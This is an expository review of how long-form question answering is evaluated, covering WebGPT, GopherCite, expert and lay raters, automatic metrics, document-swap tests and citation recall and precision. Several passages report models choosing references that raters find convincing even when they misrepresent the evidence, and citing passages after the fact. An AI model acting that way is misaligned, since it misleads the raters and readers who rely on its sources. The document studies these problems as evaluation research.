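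WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, where 75 percent of its answers were true and 54 percent were both true and informative, but people still outperformed it. Nakano and colleagues credited Bing's filtering and their instruction to prefer reliable sources. But WebGPT told one questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true, citing an unreliable page. The team suggested training on deliberately difficult questions and paying close attention to how raters judge whether sources are trustworthy.

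A supporting quotation also doesn't show that the answer depended on the evidence, which Krishna and colleagues tested using random documents. GopherCite receives the web page before it answers, but it writes the answer before picking the quotation. Menick and colleagues said they made no attempt to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the answer.

### Passages that the model chose

Raters of both systems saw only the passages that the model had selected. If a model quotes one study and leaves out several that failed to replicate it, a rater who doesn't know the field has no way to notice. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure rewards models for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. Picking the best of 64 answers strengthens this incentive. GopherCite's reward model has the same limitation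 as its raters, because it receives the quotation but not the rest of the page.

WebGPT showed early signs of accepting the assumptions in a question. The OpenAI team wrote a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. The believing questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", tended to get inaccurate answers more often. The researchers treated this as suggestive because they had only 60 questions. The experiment didn't test the raters, but a model that searches for support for a false assumption will also give its raters one-sided passages.

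Both teams suggested debate as a remedy, with one model looking for evidence against another's claims. Debate would also help with claims that no short quotation can establish. Menick and colleagues gave the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Someone could accept that claim if an opposing model failed to find a counterexample.

Raters without a background in the subject may also misread a passage that is accurate and relevant. A page about condensation around aircraft wings, for example, would seem to support the wrong explanation of jet trails. WebGPT's rule that common knowledge needs no reference has a similar weakness, because raters differ on what counts as common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues argued that checking a claim against sources is still much easier than judging its truth from scratch. That is probably right, and it is a reason to expect fewer mistakes,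 but it doesn't tell us how many remain. Xu and colleagues later examined the reasons WebGPT's raters gave for their choices.

### Tests since 2025

Neither team compared raters who had evidence with similar raters who didn't. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues ran this comparison at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Raters recruited online judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and the researchers checked these judgments against labels from more careful raters. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Nine separate groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and a tenth saw none of it.

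The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Raters without help were right 69.3 percent of the time. Showing raters search results and quotations raised this to 73.3 percent, a statistically significant but small gain. The unaided raters could search the web themselves, so the experiment measured the benefit of being given evidence over having to find it. Raters with no access to sources might have gained more.

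Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve accuracy. Raters who saw them got up to 86 percent right when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations improved from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the fact-checker was right, and did about as well as unaided raters when it was wrong (64.0 against 61.5 percent). This supports OpenAI and DeepMind's approach of giving raters passages to judge without another system's verdict.

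Jain and colleagues also tried a simple form of debate, in which raters read one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. The debate did not improve raters' accuracy, and they did significantly worse than with quotations alone. The researchers cautioned that they had not trained the model to argue both sides and that raters had twice as much text to read as in any other condition. This is a weak test of the remedy the earlier teams had proposed, but it shows that more text can cancel out the benefit of more evidence.

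The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, lowered accuracy. Training raters may therefore help at least as much as giving them quotations, though this may not hold for ELI5, where answers are paragraph-long and much harder to check than a single sentence.

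People don't always act on the evidence they see. In a small study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from ChatGPT, which gave explanations and sometimes sources. Participants agreed with ChatGPT in nine of the 13 cases where it was wrong. Broken links and disreputable sources lowered some people's confidence, but participants changed their answers between the two parts of the study in only 3 of 47 cases. The researchers reported these numbers only for context because the sample was small.

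Medical training doesn't remove the problem, according to *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 736 decisions by 46 physicians. Advice from CORA, an AI system that cites its sources, made the physicians more accurate overall. Those who started with a wrong answer corrected it specifically when they judged that CORA's citations supported its advice. This was a sensible signal to follow, because CORA was more often right when at least one citation supported its answer. But the researchers warned that higher average accuracy can hide a more dangerous kind of error, in which a physician gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.

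## What do domain experts notice that other raters miss?

Raters who see a system's quotations can check whether they support its claims but may not know what the answer leaves out. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song, Iyyer and Choi hired domain experts, people with training in the question's field, and asked them to explain every choice in writing.

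### How the experts worked

Xu and colleagues recruited experts in seven fields through Upwork, a freelancing site. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and some work experience in it, for example as a teacher. Thirty-five people took a paid trial with five question-answer pairs. Only 13 met the requirements and wanted to continue, which left chemistry, law and technology with one expert each.

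The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained on text up to June 2021, which might have included the whole ELI5 dataset. The researchers therefore collected questions posted between July and December 2021 on the forum and on AskHistorians, a stricter Reddit forum for history. They took 20 questions per field, 140 in all. For 75 of them, the experts compared a highly upvoted human answer with one from GPT-3. For the other 65, they compared a highly upvoted human answer with a less popular one, as a check on whether careless human answers had the same faults as the model's.

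GPT-3 answered without documents. Its prompt asked for a long answer with examples and references where necessary, but its answers averaged only 93 words. The experts had to choose one answer, with no ties allowed, then say whether the choice was difficult and write a paragraph explaining it. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, whereas the 2021 volunteers spent about two minutes on answer pairs that were often longer. The pay was $3.25 per question, or $845 for all 260 judgments. At the reported pace, that is $6.50 to $13 an hour.

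### Which answers they preferred

| Field | Experts | Judgments of GPT-3 against a human | Preferred GPT-3 (%) | Preferred the more upvoted of two human answers (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 30 | 53.3 | 76.7 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 20 | 65 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 50 | 70 | – |
| Economics | 2 | 20 | 90 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 90 | 60 | – |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 60 | 40 | – |
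| History | 3 | 45 | 24.4 | 80 | 0.65 |
| Average of the fields | | | 61.8 | 62.4 | |

Xu and colleagues reported that experts slightly preferred GPT-3, at 61.8 percent. That figure averages the seven fields equally, so the ten judgments in law count as much as the 45 in history. If each judgment counts equally, the experts chose GPT-3 in 78 of 145 cases, or 54 percent, close to an even split. Excluding history, they chose it in 67 of 100. The 90 percent preference in law comes from one expert who judged ten pairs.

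An even split was still a large change from 2021, when volunteers who had a preference chose the human reference over Krishna and colleagues' system about four times out of five. The raters and questions differed, but GPT-3 had probably come close to the quality of a popular forum answer in most of these fields.

ELI5 uses the most upvoted answer as its reference. When experts compared two human answers, they preferred the more popular one in 74 of 115 judgments, about 64 percent. Forum votes therefore contain some information about quality, but an expert would often have picked a different reference.

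### How often they agreed

Fleiss' kappa compares the observed rate of agreement $P_o$ with the rate $P_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

When raters choose each of two options about equally often, $P_e$ is 0.5. The kappa of 0.40 in economics then means the two economists agreed on 14 of the 20 pairs, or 70 percent. The historians, with a kappa of 0.65, agreed a little more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers put agreement between any two experts in the same field at about 80 percent overall.

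WebGPT's raters, who were not specialists but could see references, agreed 73 percent of the time. That is close to the experts' rate, but the two figures aren't fully comparable. WebGPT's raters could choose a tie, and their comparisons included a different share of easy pairs, since the experts agreed more often about two human answers than about a human answer and a model's. Training in the field may have raised agreement somewhat, but it didn't produce a consensus. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found only 55 percent agreement among experts who compared research reports, on a stricter count of ties.

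The written reasons explain some of the disagreement. One question asked how a speaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. One physicist rejected an answer that compared sound to ocean waves, saying that ocean waves are transverse (the water moves across the wave's direction of travel) while sound waves are longitudinal. The other physicist chose that answer because the ocean comparison made it easier to understand. Xu and colleagues argue that neither expert failed in such cases, because they valued different qualities. That seems right here, but experts also make mistakes, which may explain some of the other disagreements. Even the first physicist's correction was a simplification, since water near the surface moves in loops.

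### What they wrote about

To compare experts with other raters, the researchers randomly sampled 50 comments from the experts and 50 from WebGPT's raters, all comparing a model's answer with a human one. For each comment, they marked which of nine qualities it mentioned and which of those decided the rater's choice.

Factual accuracy came up in 36 of the experts' comments and 20 of the other raters' comments. One question asked whether the body absorbs all blood clots. A Reddit user with a clotting disorder replied that he took blood thinners to make clots break down faster. A rater without medical knowledge would have little reason to doubt a patient's account of his own treatment, but an expert pointed out that blood thinners can't break down clots. They mainly stop clots from growing while the body dissolves them.

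Completeness, meaning that an answer covers everything the question calls for, was decisive in 12 of the experts' comments and 6 of the other raters'. WebGPT's raters more often based their choice on conciseness or specific details, which are surface features. Any rater can see that an answer is brief, but has to know the topic to see that it omits the main cause.

Experts can also misjudge completeness. One question asked why people go bald on top but keep the hair at the sides. An expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it gave a hormonal and an environmental cause, while the human answer gave only one theory. GPT-3's environmental cause was that the hair at the sides gets less sun. That is doubtful, because the usual explanation is that follicles on top inherit a greater sensitivity to a hormone. The expert may therefore have given the answer credit for an error. The expert did notice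 that neither answer mentioned genetics.

Ease of understanding was the most decisive quality for experts and other raters alike, and the two groups cited it equally often. This is a sensible priority for a forum that promises simple explanations. It also means that an expert's overall preference is often a judgment of the writing, even if the expert has noticed errors.

### Did expertise cause the difference?

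The difference in how often the two groups mentioned accuracy is too large to be chance alone. For two groups of $n$ comments, of which $a$ and $b$ mention a quality, a standard test is

$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2n\,p(1-p)}}, \qquad p = \frac{a+b}{2n}.$$

For accuracy, 36 against 20 gives $z \approx 3.2$, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. For completeness, 12 against 6 gives only about 1.6, and a gap that wide would arise by chance roughly one time in eight. The test also treats the comments as independent, although the experts' 50 came from at most 13 people. The completeness finding is therefore only suggestive.

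The two groups also judged different answers. The other raters compared answers that WebGPT wrote from web pages with answers by contractors who used the same browser. The experts read answers that GPT-3 wrote without a browser and answers by Reddit users who rarely cited anything. The experts' set probably contained more factual errors, so they would have been mentioned more often even if the raters had been the same.

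The instructions differed too. Xu and colleagues asked experts to cover certain points, including whether each answer addressed every part of the question and whether it contained incorrect information. Experts who found an error had to quote it, explain it, and give a link if they could. Comments were optional for WebGPT's raters. The experts' comments averaged 174 words and those of WebGPT's raters 46, so the experts had far more room to mention any quality. This affects the counts of mentions more than the counts of decisive factors, but the evidence for a difference in decisive factors is weaker.

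Raters also meant different things by "accuracy." OpenAI had told its raters to check whether the references supported each claim, and one of them objected that an answer called pi bonds the weakest chemical bonds when, according to its sources, they were only weaker than sigma bonds. The expert who rejected the claim about blood thinners was instead judging whether it was true.

Xu and colleagues concluded that experts are better judges of factuality. Experts did write about factuality more, but nobody checked how many of the errors they reported were real, or how many they missed. Bolotova and colleagues could count the errors crowdworkers overlooked because they had planted errors in the WikiHow answers. Giving the same altered answers to cooks and mechanics would have tested Xu and colleagues' conclusion directly.

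### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

Several later studies, mostly in medicine and mental health, gave the same texts to domain experts and other raters. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience compared physicians' and ChatGPT's replies to the same 70 questions about medication.

| Evaluator | Found errors in physicians' replies (%) | Found errors in ChatGPT's replies (%) | Preferred the physicians' reply (%) |
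|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5.7 | 45.7 | 98.6 |
| Advanced | 7.1 | 32.9 | 97.1 |
| Expert | 17.1 | 55.7 | 100 |

The expert reported the most errors, as expected from the 2023 study, but the advanced evaluator found fewer in ChatGPT's replies than the beginner did. The expert was also the harshest on the physicians, so part of the difference may be personal strictness. The evaluators agreed poorly about which replies contained errors, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.49, compared with 0.94 for overall preference. They still chose the same reply almost every time because one source was so much better. A beginner's ratings would have been enough to rank the two sources of advice, but not to identify what was wrong with either.

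The closest match to ELI5 is *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 posts from AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model wrote them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, with ChatGPT ahead on accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople gave all three similar, favourable ratings.

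The two groups rated different things, so this result supports the 2023 finding less strongly than it appears to. Physicians scored accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while laypeople scored how easy an answer was to understand, how far they could act on it and how much they trusted it. Answers can be equally easy to understand and differ in accuracy, so the laypeople may not have missed anything that Afolabi and colleagues asked them to find. Physicians also flagged made-up facts in at most 0.7 percent of their ratings of any model, so there were few for laypeople to catch. One result does suggest that the groups' priorities conflict, because the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more complete and accurate tended to be the ones that laypeople found harder to understand.

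In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained raters and 94 laypeople used nearly the same form to judge GPT-5.6's replies to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. The form covered three kinds of endorsement, in which the reply accepts the writer's view of who is to blame or what went wrong. In 60 replies, the two trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the majority of lay raters caught 18 of those, or 60 percent. They did better on comforting language, catching 86 percent.

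This is the most direct evidence that non-experts overlook something trained people see, even when the form tells them to look for it. The lay raters also found replies written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement. But there were only 30 instances, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that lay raters caught runs from 42 to 75 percent. The trained raters didn't agree well about endorsement either, with a kappa of 0.40, the same as the economists in 2023. Endorsing someone's account of a quarrel is also a very different fault from a factual error, such as giving the wrong cause of jet trails.

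*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), a study of similar material, also found lay raters more generous than experts. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 components of empathy.

These studies support the claim that trained raters are stricter than laypeople and tell answers apart in ways that laypeople don't. There is less support for the narrower claim that non-experts care less about completeness. In Jahan and colleagues' data, which are mostly votes by ordinary internet users, completeness was one of the two strongest predictors of people's choices, although the automatic completeness score may partly measure length.

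### Automatic scores against the experts

Xu and colleagues also tested whether 12 automatic metrics could predict which answer a person would choose, counting how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time. For the experts' data, they used 129 pairs, apparently leaving out the 11 on which two experts disagreed and no third could break the tie.

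| Method | Experts' choices (%) | WebGPT against a human (%) | Two WebGPT answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 68 | 52 | 57 |
| ROUGE | 58 | 53 | 53 |
| BERTScore | 57 | 57 | 51 |
| BLEURT | 62 | 52 | 54 |
| Likelihood of the question given the answer | 63 | 58 | 51 |
| Longformer, trained on human choices | 67 | 62 | 59 |
| GPT-3, trained on human choices | 69 | 55 | 59 |
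| Agreement between two people | 80 | 73 | 73 |

BERTScore and BLEURT use language models to compare an answer with a reference, so they can recognise paraphrases that ROUGE would miss. They did little better than ROUGE, perhaps because a good answer that uses a different analogy isn't a paraphrase of the reference. The fifth method in the table doesn't use a reference. It uses a language model to estimate how likely the question is given only the answer, on the theory that a relevant answer makes its question easy to guess.

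The researchers trained the last two methods on about 9,000 choices by WebGPT's raters. Both predicted the experts' choices about as well as answer length did. With 129 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 points, so the differences between 67, 68 and 69 percent could be due to chance. None of the methods reached the 80 percent agreement between experts. The researchers didn't test whether a metric trained on experts' choices would do better, and 260 judgments would have been too few to train one.

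They also ran a small pilot in which a later GPT-3 model chose between the answers after seeing two examples. On 49 pairs where all the experts in a field had agreed, the model agreed with them about 82 percent of the time, including 13 out of 13 in history and 8 out of 13 in physics. That was promising for 2023, but these were the clearest cases, and in history a program might have done well just by picking the longer answer.

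### Why longer answers won

Experts preferred the longer answer in 68 percent of their comparisons, a higher share than in any other set of overall preferences that Xu and colleagues tested. This is some evidence against the idea that surface features sway mainly non-experts. When WebGPT's raters judged coherence, they chose the shorter answer in 62 percent of comparisons with human answers.

One explanation is that experts want complete answers, which need more words. In the history comparisons with GPT-3, the human answers averaged 356 words and GPT-3's about 85, and the historians chose the human answer three times out of four. A question about the causes of a war probably can't get a good answer in 85 words. In economics and law, where the experts liked GPT-3 best, its typical answer was more than 50 percent longer than the typical human one in the whole collection. But experts, like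 other readers, may also take length as a sign of effort. Separating the two explanations would require answers that differ in length but not content, or in content but not length, and the 2023 study had neither.

Newer preference data leave the same ambiguity. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66 percent of the raters' advantage over chance in picking the better text was associated with length. The researchers caution against calling this a bias, because the better texts in their data were longer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred responses were only slightly longer on average and that length alone couldn't separate them from rejected ones. How well length predicts a choice seems to depend heavily on which answers people compare. A study that reports a win for a system with longer answers should therefore also report how often the longer answer won.

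Xu and colleagues advise judging each quality separately, and automatic metrics also worked better on one quality at a time. QAFactEval, a metric from summarization research, generates questions from a text and checks whether the source documents give the same answers. It predicted WebGPT raters' overall preferences no better than chance when a person had written one of the answers, but it matched their judgments of factual accuracy 69 percent of the time, more often than any other metric. Those raters had judged accuracy by the references, the same documents QAFactEval compared with the answer.

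## How do evaluators now check that an answer rests on its documents?

The raters of WebGPT and GopherCite tested support, meaning whether the documents back up what an answer says, regardless of how the system produced it. In 2021, Krishna and colleagues tested dependence, meaning whether the answer would change if the documents changed, by giving their system random documents. They wrote that its answers were not "grounded" in the documents, a word that covers both ideas, but they had shown only that the answers barely depended on them.

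Suppose someone asks how to protect electronics from a solar flare. A model that learned about Faraday cages in training writes three sentences: a Faraday cage protects electronics, it is a conducting enclosure, and it blocks electric fields. A search program then finds an encyclopedia article on Faraday cages and attaches it to each sentence. A rater who opens the article finds that it backs all three, so support is 100 percent. But dependence is zero, because the model finished the sentences before the search and would have written the same ones if the search had turned up an article about a railway station.

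In this case the reader gets a true answer and a useful reference. But the model may have learned something false, such as the air-pressure explanation of jet trails. The program searches for pages that support the answer, so a page about engine exhaust would not lead it to correct the mistake.

An answer can also draw on its documents without being supported by them. In one case from *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, the documents explained that explosions produce larger P waves (a fast type of seismic wave) than earthquakes do. The model copied most of its wording from the documents but wrote that earthquakes produce the larger P waves.

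Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, defined a citation as "faithful" only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause it. In their example, a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The output looks the same whether the model read this on the page or remembered it from training, so a test of dependence has to change the documents and check whether the answer changes.

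### Later document swaps

Krishna and colleagues recommended that other researchers also report a random-document control. *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports one for RBG, a system whose generator is based on BART. A separate module estimates how likely each retrieved sentence is to contain evidence, and the generator can copy words from the highest-scoring sentences. RBG overtook Krishna and colleagues' system on the KILT leaderboard for ELI5, with a combined score of 2.62. It is probably the entry listed under "somebody" in HyperAI's copy of the leaderboard.

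They ran the control on MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries with answers by crowdworkers, not on ELI5. When they replaced the retrieved passages with random Wikipedia paragraphs at answering time, ROUGE-L fell from 24.72 to 22.84. This 1.88-point drop is more than eight times the 0.22-point drop that Krishna and colleagues measured on ELI5. RBG's answers therefore depended on its passages, but part of the drop may have occurred because irrelevant text made the answers worse. BART with no documents scored 23.26, higher than RBG with random paragraphs.

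For ELI5, Su and colleagues reported only how the score varied with the quality of the passages. One measure of quality was how much of the reference answer's wording the passages contained.

| Overlap between passages and reference answer | ELI5: questions | ELI5: ROUGE-L | MS MARCO: questions | MS MARCO: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,570 | 26.35 | 6,980 | 24.72 |
| Above 0.4 | 460 | 27.09 | 3,493 | 28.59 |
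| Above 0.6 | 109 | 27.52 | 1,470 | 34.38 |
| Above 0.8 | 27 | 27.17 | 489 | 46.29 |

On MS MARCO the score rose by more than 20 points as the passages got closer to the reference. Some of that rise is automatic, because a system that copies from a passage will match a reference with the same wording. On ELI5 the score rose by about one point, so RBG seems to have gained little even from passages that contained much of the reference. Su and colleagues wrote that better documents always bring better answers, but the ELI5 scores only weakly support that claim.

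The table also fits the explanation that Reddit answers share too little with Wikipedia to reward a generator for using it. Half of the MS MARCO questions had an overlap above 0.4, compared with 29 percent of the ELI5 questions. But the experiment didn't isolate this cause, because RBG was also a new design built to rely on documents.

The 2023 study of retrieval augmentation used the control on ELI5 again. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a much smaller open model, without training either further on the dataset. The models answered 271 test questions under several conditions, including with no documents, with the documents WebGPT had retrieved for the question, and with the documents WebGPT had retrieved for a different question.

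The researchers then counted how many sentences in each answer were supported by WebGPT's documents for that question, whatever the model itself had been given. An automatic checker did this for all the questions. For 100 of them, three human raters also judged each sentence, except in answers written from random documents.

| Model | Documents received | Words per answer | Supported sentences, automatic checker (%) | Supported sentences, human raters (%) |
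|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | 219 | 34.0 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | for a different question | 183 | 33.5 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | for this question | 185 | 73.5 | 85 |
| Alpaca | none | 113 | 32.1 | 23 |
| Alpaca | for a different question | 121 | 27.8 | – |
| Alpaca | for this question | 145 | 59.8 | 61 |

The relevant documents roughly doubled the share of supported sentences, while the irrelevant ones left it about the same or slightly lower, so these models clearly used the documents. The researchers suggested that this differs from the 2021 result because Krishna and colleagues' generator had rarely received relevant passages in training and could have memorised answers to repeated questions. The researchers tested neither explanation, and GPT-3.5 was also far larger than the 2021 model.

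The human ratings also show how often documents can support sentences that weren't based on them. WebGPT's documents supported 22 percent of the sentences that GPT-3.5 had written without them. Like the sentences about the Faraday cage, these came from memory and happened to match a page. When GPT-3.5 received the documents, they supported 85 percent of its sentences, and only the 63-point difference is evidence that it used them.

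The same subtraction would have shown that the 2021 system's answers depended little on the retrieved passages. In the closest check that Krishna and colleagues reported, which measured overlap in nouns, names and numbers, those passages made a difference of only 2.7 points.

The random documents also shortened GPT-3.5's answers by about as much as the relevant ones did. A comparison with and without documents can therefore pick up the effect of extra text in the input, regardless of its content. Testing with random documents separates this effect from that of the content. The study measured what the answers contained, not their quality, so it doesn't contradict the 2021 finding that volunteers had no clear preference for answers from retrieved passages.

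### Citations that follow the wording

Many systems now cite a passage after each sentence, and readers may take the citation as a record of where the sentence came from. Wallat and colleagues tested whether it is, using Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite documents. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, with five passages for each. They then took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. Because the added phrase had no context, it gave the model no reason to cite that passage.

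The model cited the altered passage for the phrase in 12 percent of cases when the passage came from a random document. The figure was 57 percent when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when it had cited the passage for something else. These percentages cover only cases where the phrase reappeared in the second answer, about two thirds of the total. Wallat and colleagues interpreted them as suggesting that the model often writes an answer first and then looks for a passage with matching words, which they called post-rationalization.

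Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They measured the effect of the planted words as

$$P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted}).$$

In one example, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

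Planting words in retrieved passages that the model had not cited moved the citation in 14.0 percent of cases on Natural Questions, and in 14.8 and 9.1 percent on two other sets of questions with Wikipedia passages. With nothing planted, the figure is zero by design, because the model receives its original input and gives its original answer.

The control mattered more for passages the model had already cited for another sentence. If the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited the altered passage 79 to 90 percent of the time. It had cited all of those passages before the change, so the planted words lowered the rate from 100 percent. Wallat and colleagues' 55 percent is less prone to this problem, because they describe counting only citations attached to the planted phrase.

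It is unclear why the 2026 rates are so much lower than 57 percent. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, even when the planted words did not reappear, but this explains only part of the gap. When they planted nothing, the four words came back in 60 to 74 percent of answers. Even if all the moved citations came from answers that repeated the words, counting only those answers would raise 14 percent to about 20. The models, the planted phrases and most of the questions also differed.

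They also tested three search systems that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. This training did not measurably improve the citations. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points, but it could have missed a smaller one. One system did significantly worse than the original model on one dataset, by 3.0 points.

The planting test is about citations and doesn't show whether the answer came from memory. The model may have learned Ledger's name from the article about him and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledged that the model may have been following its instructions to answer from the passages, since the planted words were in the passage. They did not check by hand how often this applied.

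The results also do not transfer directly to ELI5. Most of the questions had short factual answers, and the rate was lowest, at 2.9 percent, on the dataset with web passages and longer answers. The test would not have worked on the 2021 system, because its answers had no citations.

### Scoring support sentence by sentence

The usual way to score support is to split the answer into sentences and check each one against the pages it cites. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two scores for this. Citation recall is the share of sentences that the cited pages fully support:

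$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences with full support from their citations}}{\text{sentences that need a source}}.$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that do their job:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{partial}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that fully support their sentence on their own. $T_{\text{partial}}$ is the number that support part of their sentence, counted only when the citations together support the whole sentence and no single one does. Liu and colleagues required a source for every statement about the world, even an obvious one, whereas WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge without a reference.

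An answer about jellyfish shows how the scores work.

| Sentence | Pages cited | What a rater finds |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish have no brain. | A | A fully supports it |
| Their nerves sense light and touch. | A and B | A covers only light, B only touch |
| They use these nerves to hunt in teams. | C | C says nothing of the kind |
| They are more than 95 percent water. | none | No source to check |

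Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50 percent. Three of the four citations help support their sentences, so citation precision is 75 percent. The fourth sentence is true, but a reader has no source to check it against. Liu and colleagues stressed that the scores measure whether readers can verify an answer, not whether it is true.

They used the scores to audit four search engines that wrote answers with citations in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The 34 crowdworkers took about four minutes per answer. Across 1,450 queries, recall averaged 51.5 percent and precision averaged 74.5 percent, almost the same as for the jellyfish answer.

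The queries included 150 old questions from the KILT version of ELI5 and 150 new ones from the forum. The researchers submitted the new questions within five minutes of posting so that the engines could not find the forum's own answers. In a longer version of the paper, Liu and colleagues report average recall of 48.5 percent for the old questions and 46.0 percent for the new ones. YouChat, which rarely cited anything, scored below 5 percent on both. The other three engines scored between 58 and 67 percent.

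Raters also scored how useful each answer seemed before they saw its citations. YouChat scored highest on usefulness, at 4.62 out of 5, and lowest on both citation measures. Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and precision. The averages for the four engines reproduce this figure, so it seems to rest on only four points and is weak evidence of a general rule. The researchers suggested that some engines copied sentences closely from web pages, which made the sentences easy to verify but not always relevant.

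### ALCE

Human audits are slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the check in a benchmark called ALCE. It includes 1,000 ELI5 questions with a collection of 899 million web passages. The checker is a natural language inference model, which takes two texts and decides whether the first implies the second. If $s_i$ is a sentence, $C_i$ is its set of cited passages, and $\phi$ is 1 when the checker finds that the passages imply the sentence, then

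$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[C_i \neq \emptyset]\,\cdot\,\phi(C_i, s_i).$$

ALCE's precision is slightly stricter than the audit's. Even when the cited passages together support a sentence, ALCE rejects a citation if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other passages are enough without it. If a sentence said that jellyfish nerves sense light and touch, and cited two pages that mention only light and one that mentions only touch, the audit would credit all three citations, but ALCE would credit only the one for touch.

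The ELI5 study of retrieval augmentation tested the same checker against human ratings. The checker was more than 80 percent accurate on average, but less reliable than people. It measured a 40-point difference between GPT-3.5's answers with and without documents, while the human raters found a 63-point difference. The two figures cover different numbers of questions, but an automatic checker may well understate how much a model used its documents.

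In ALCE, about half of what ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote on ELI5 lacked full support from the passages they cited. Both were 2023 models, working from passages found by a simple keyword search.

Gao and colleagues also tested the arrangement in the Faraday example. ChatGPT answered from memory, and a program then attached the best match from 100 retrieved passages to each sentence. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, these answers contained 38.3 percent of the expected facts, against 40.4 percent for answers written from documents. But their citation recall was only 26.7 percent, against 73.6 percent. Checking support can therefore catch much of this after-the-fact citation, at least when the matching is crude. The sentences that passed still received full credit, although ChatGPT had not used a document to write them.

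The 2021 system would have scored zero on citation recall because it cited nothing. If evaluators had treated its seven retrieved paragraphs as the sources for every sentence, most sentences would probably have failed, because at least one of the seven came from an accepted page for only about 23 percent of the questions. The low score would have been a fair warning to readers, but it could have looked like a problem with the retriever alone. A better retriever would have raised the score even though the generator still ignored the passages.

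A poor answer can also be well supported by its documents. Copying the top passage, or only its first two sentences, and citing it earns an almost perfect citation score. ALCE therefore scores fluency and correctness too. The whole passage scores poorly on fluency because it is much longer than a human answer, and the two sentences score poorly on correctness because they leave out too much.

### People and models as judges of support

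In 2024, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, added a track for systems that retrieve documents and generate answers from them. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on answers from 45 submissions to 36 queries. Each judge read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then rated the passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none. The judges did not check the remaining citations, to keep the cost down.

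TREC gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted recall averages these weights over all sentences, counting uncited sentences as 0, and weighted precision averages them over the citations judged. The jellyfish answer gets 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.5 points, so its recall is 1.5/4, or 37.5 percent, and its precision is 1.5/3, or 50 percent. The same answer scored 50 and 75 percent under the 2023 audit's rules, so scores from the two methods are not comparable.

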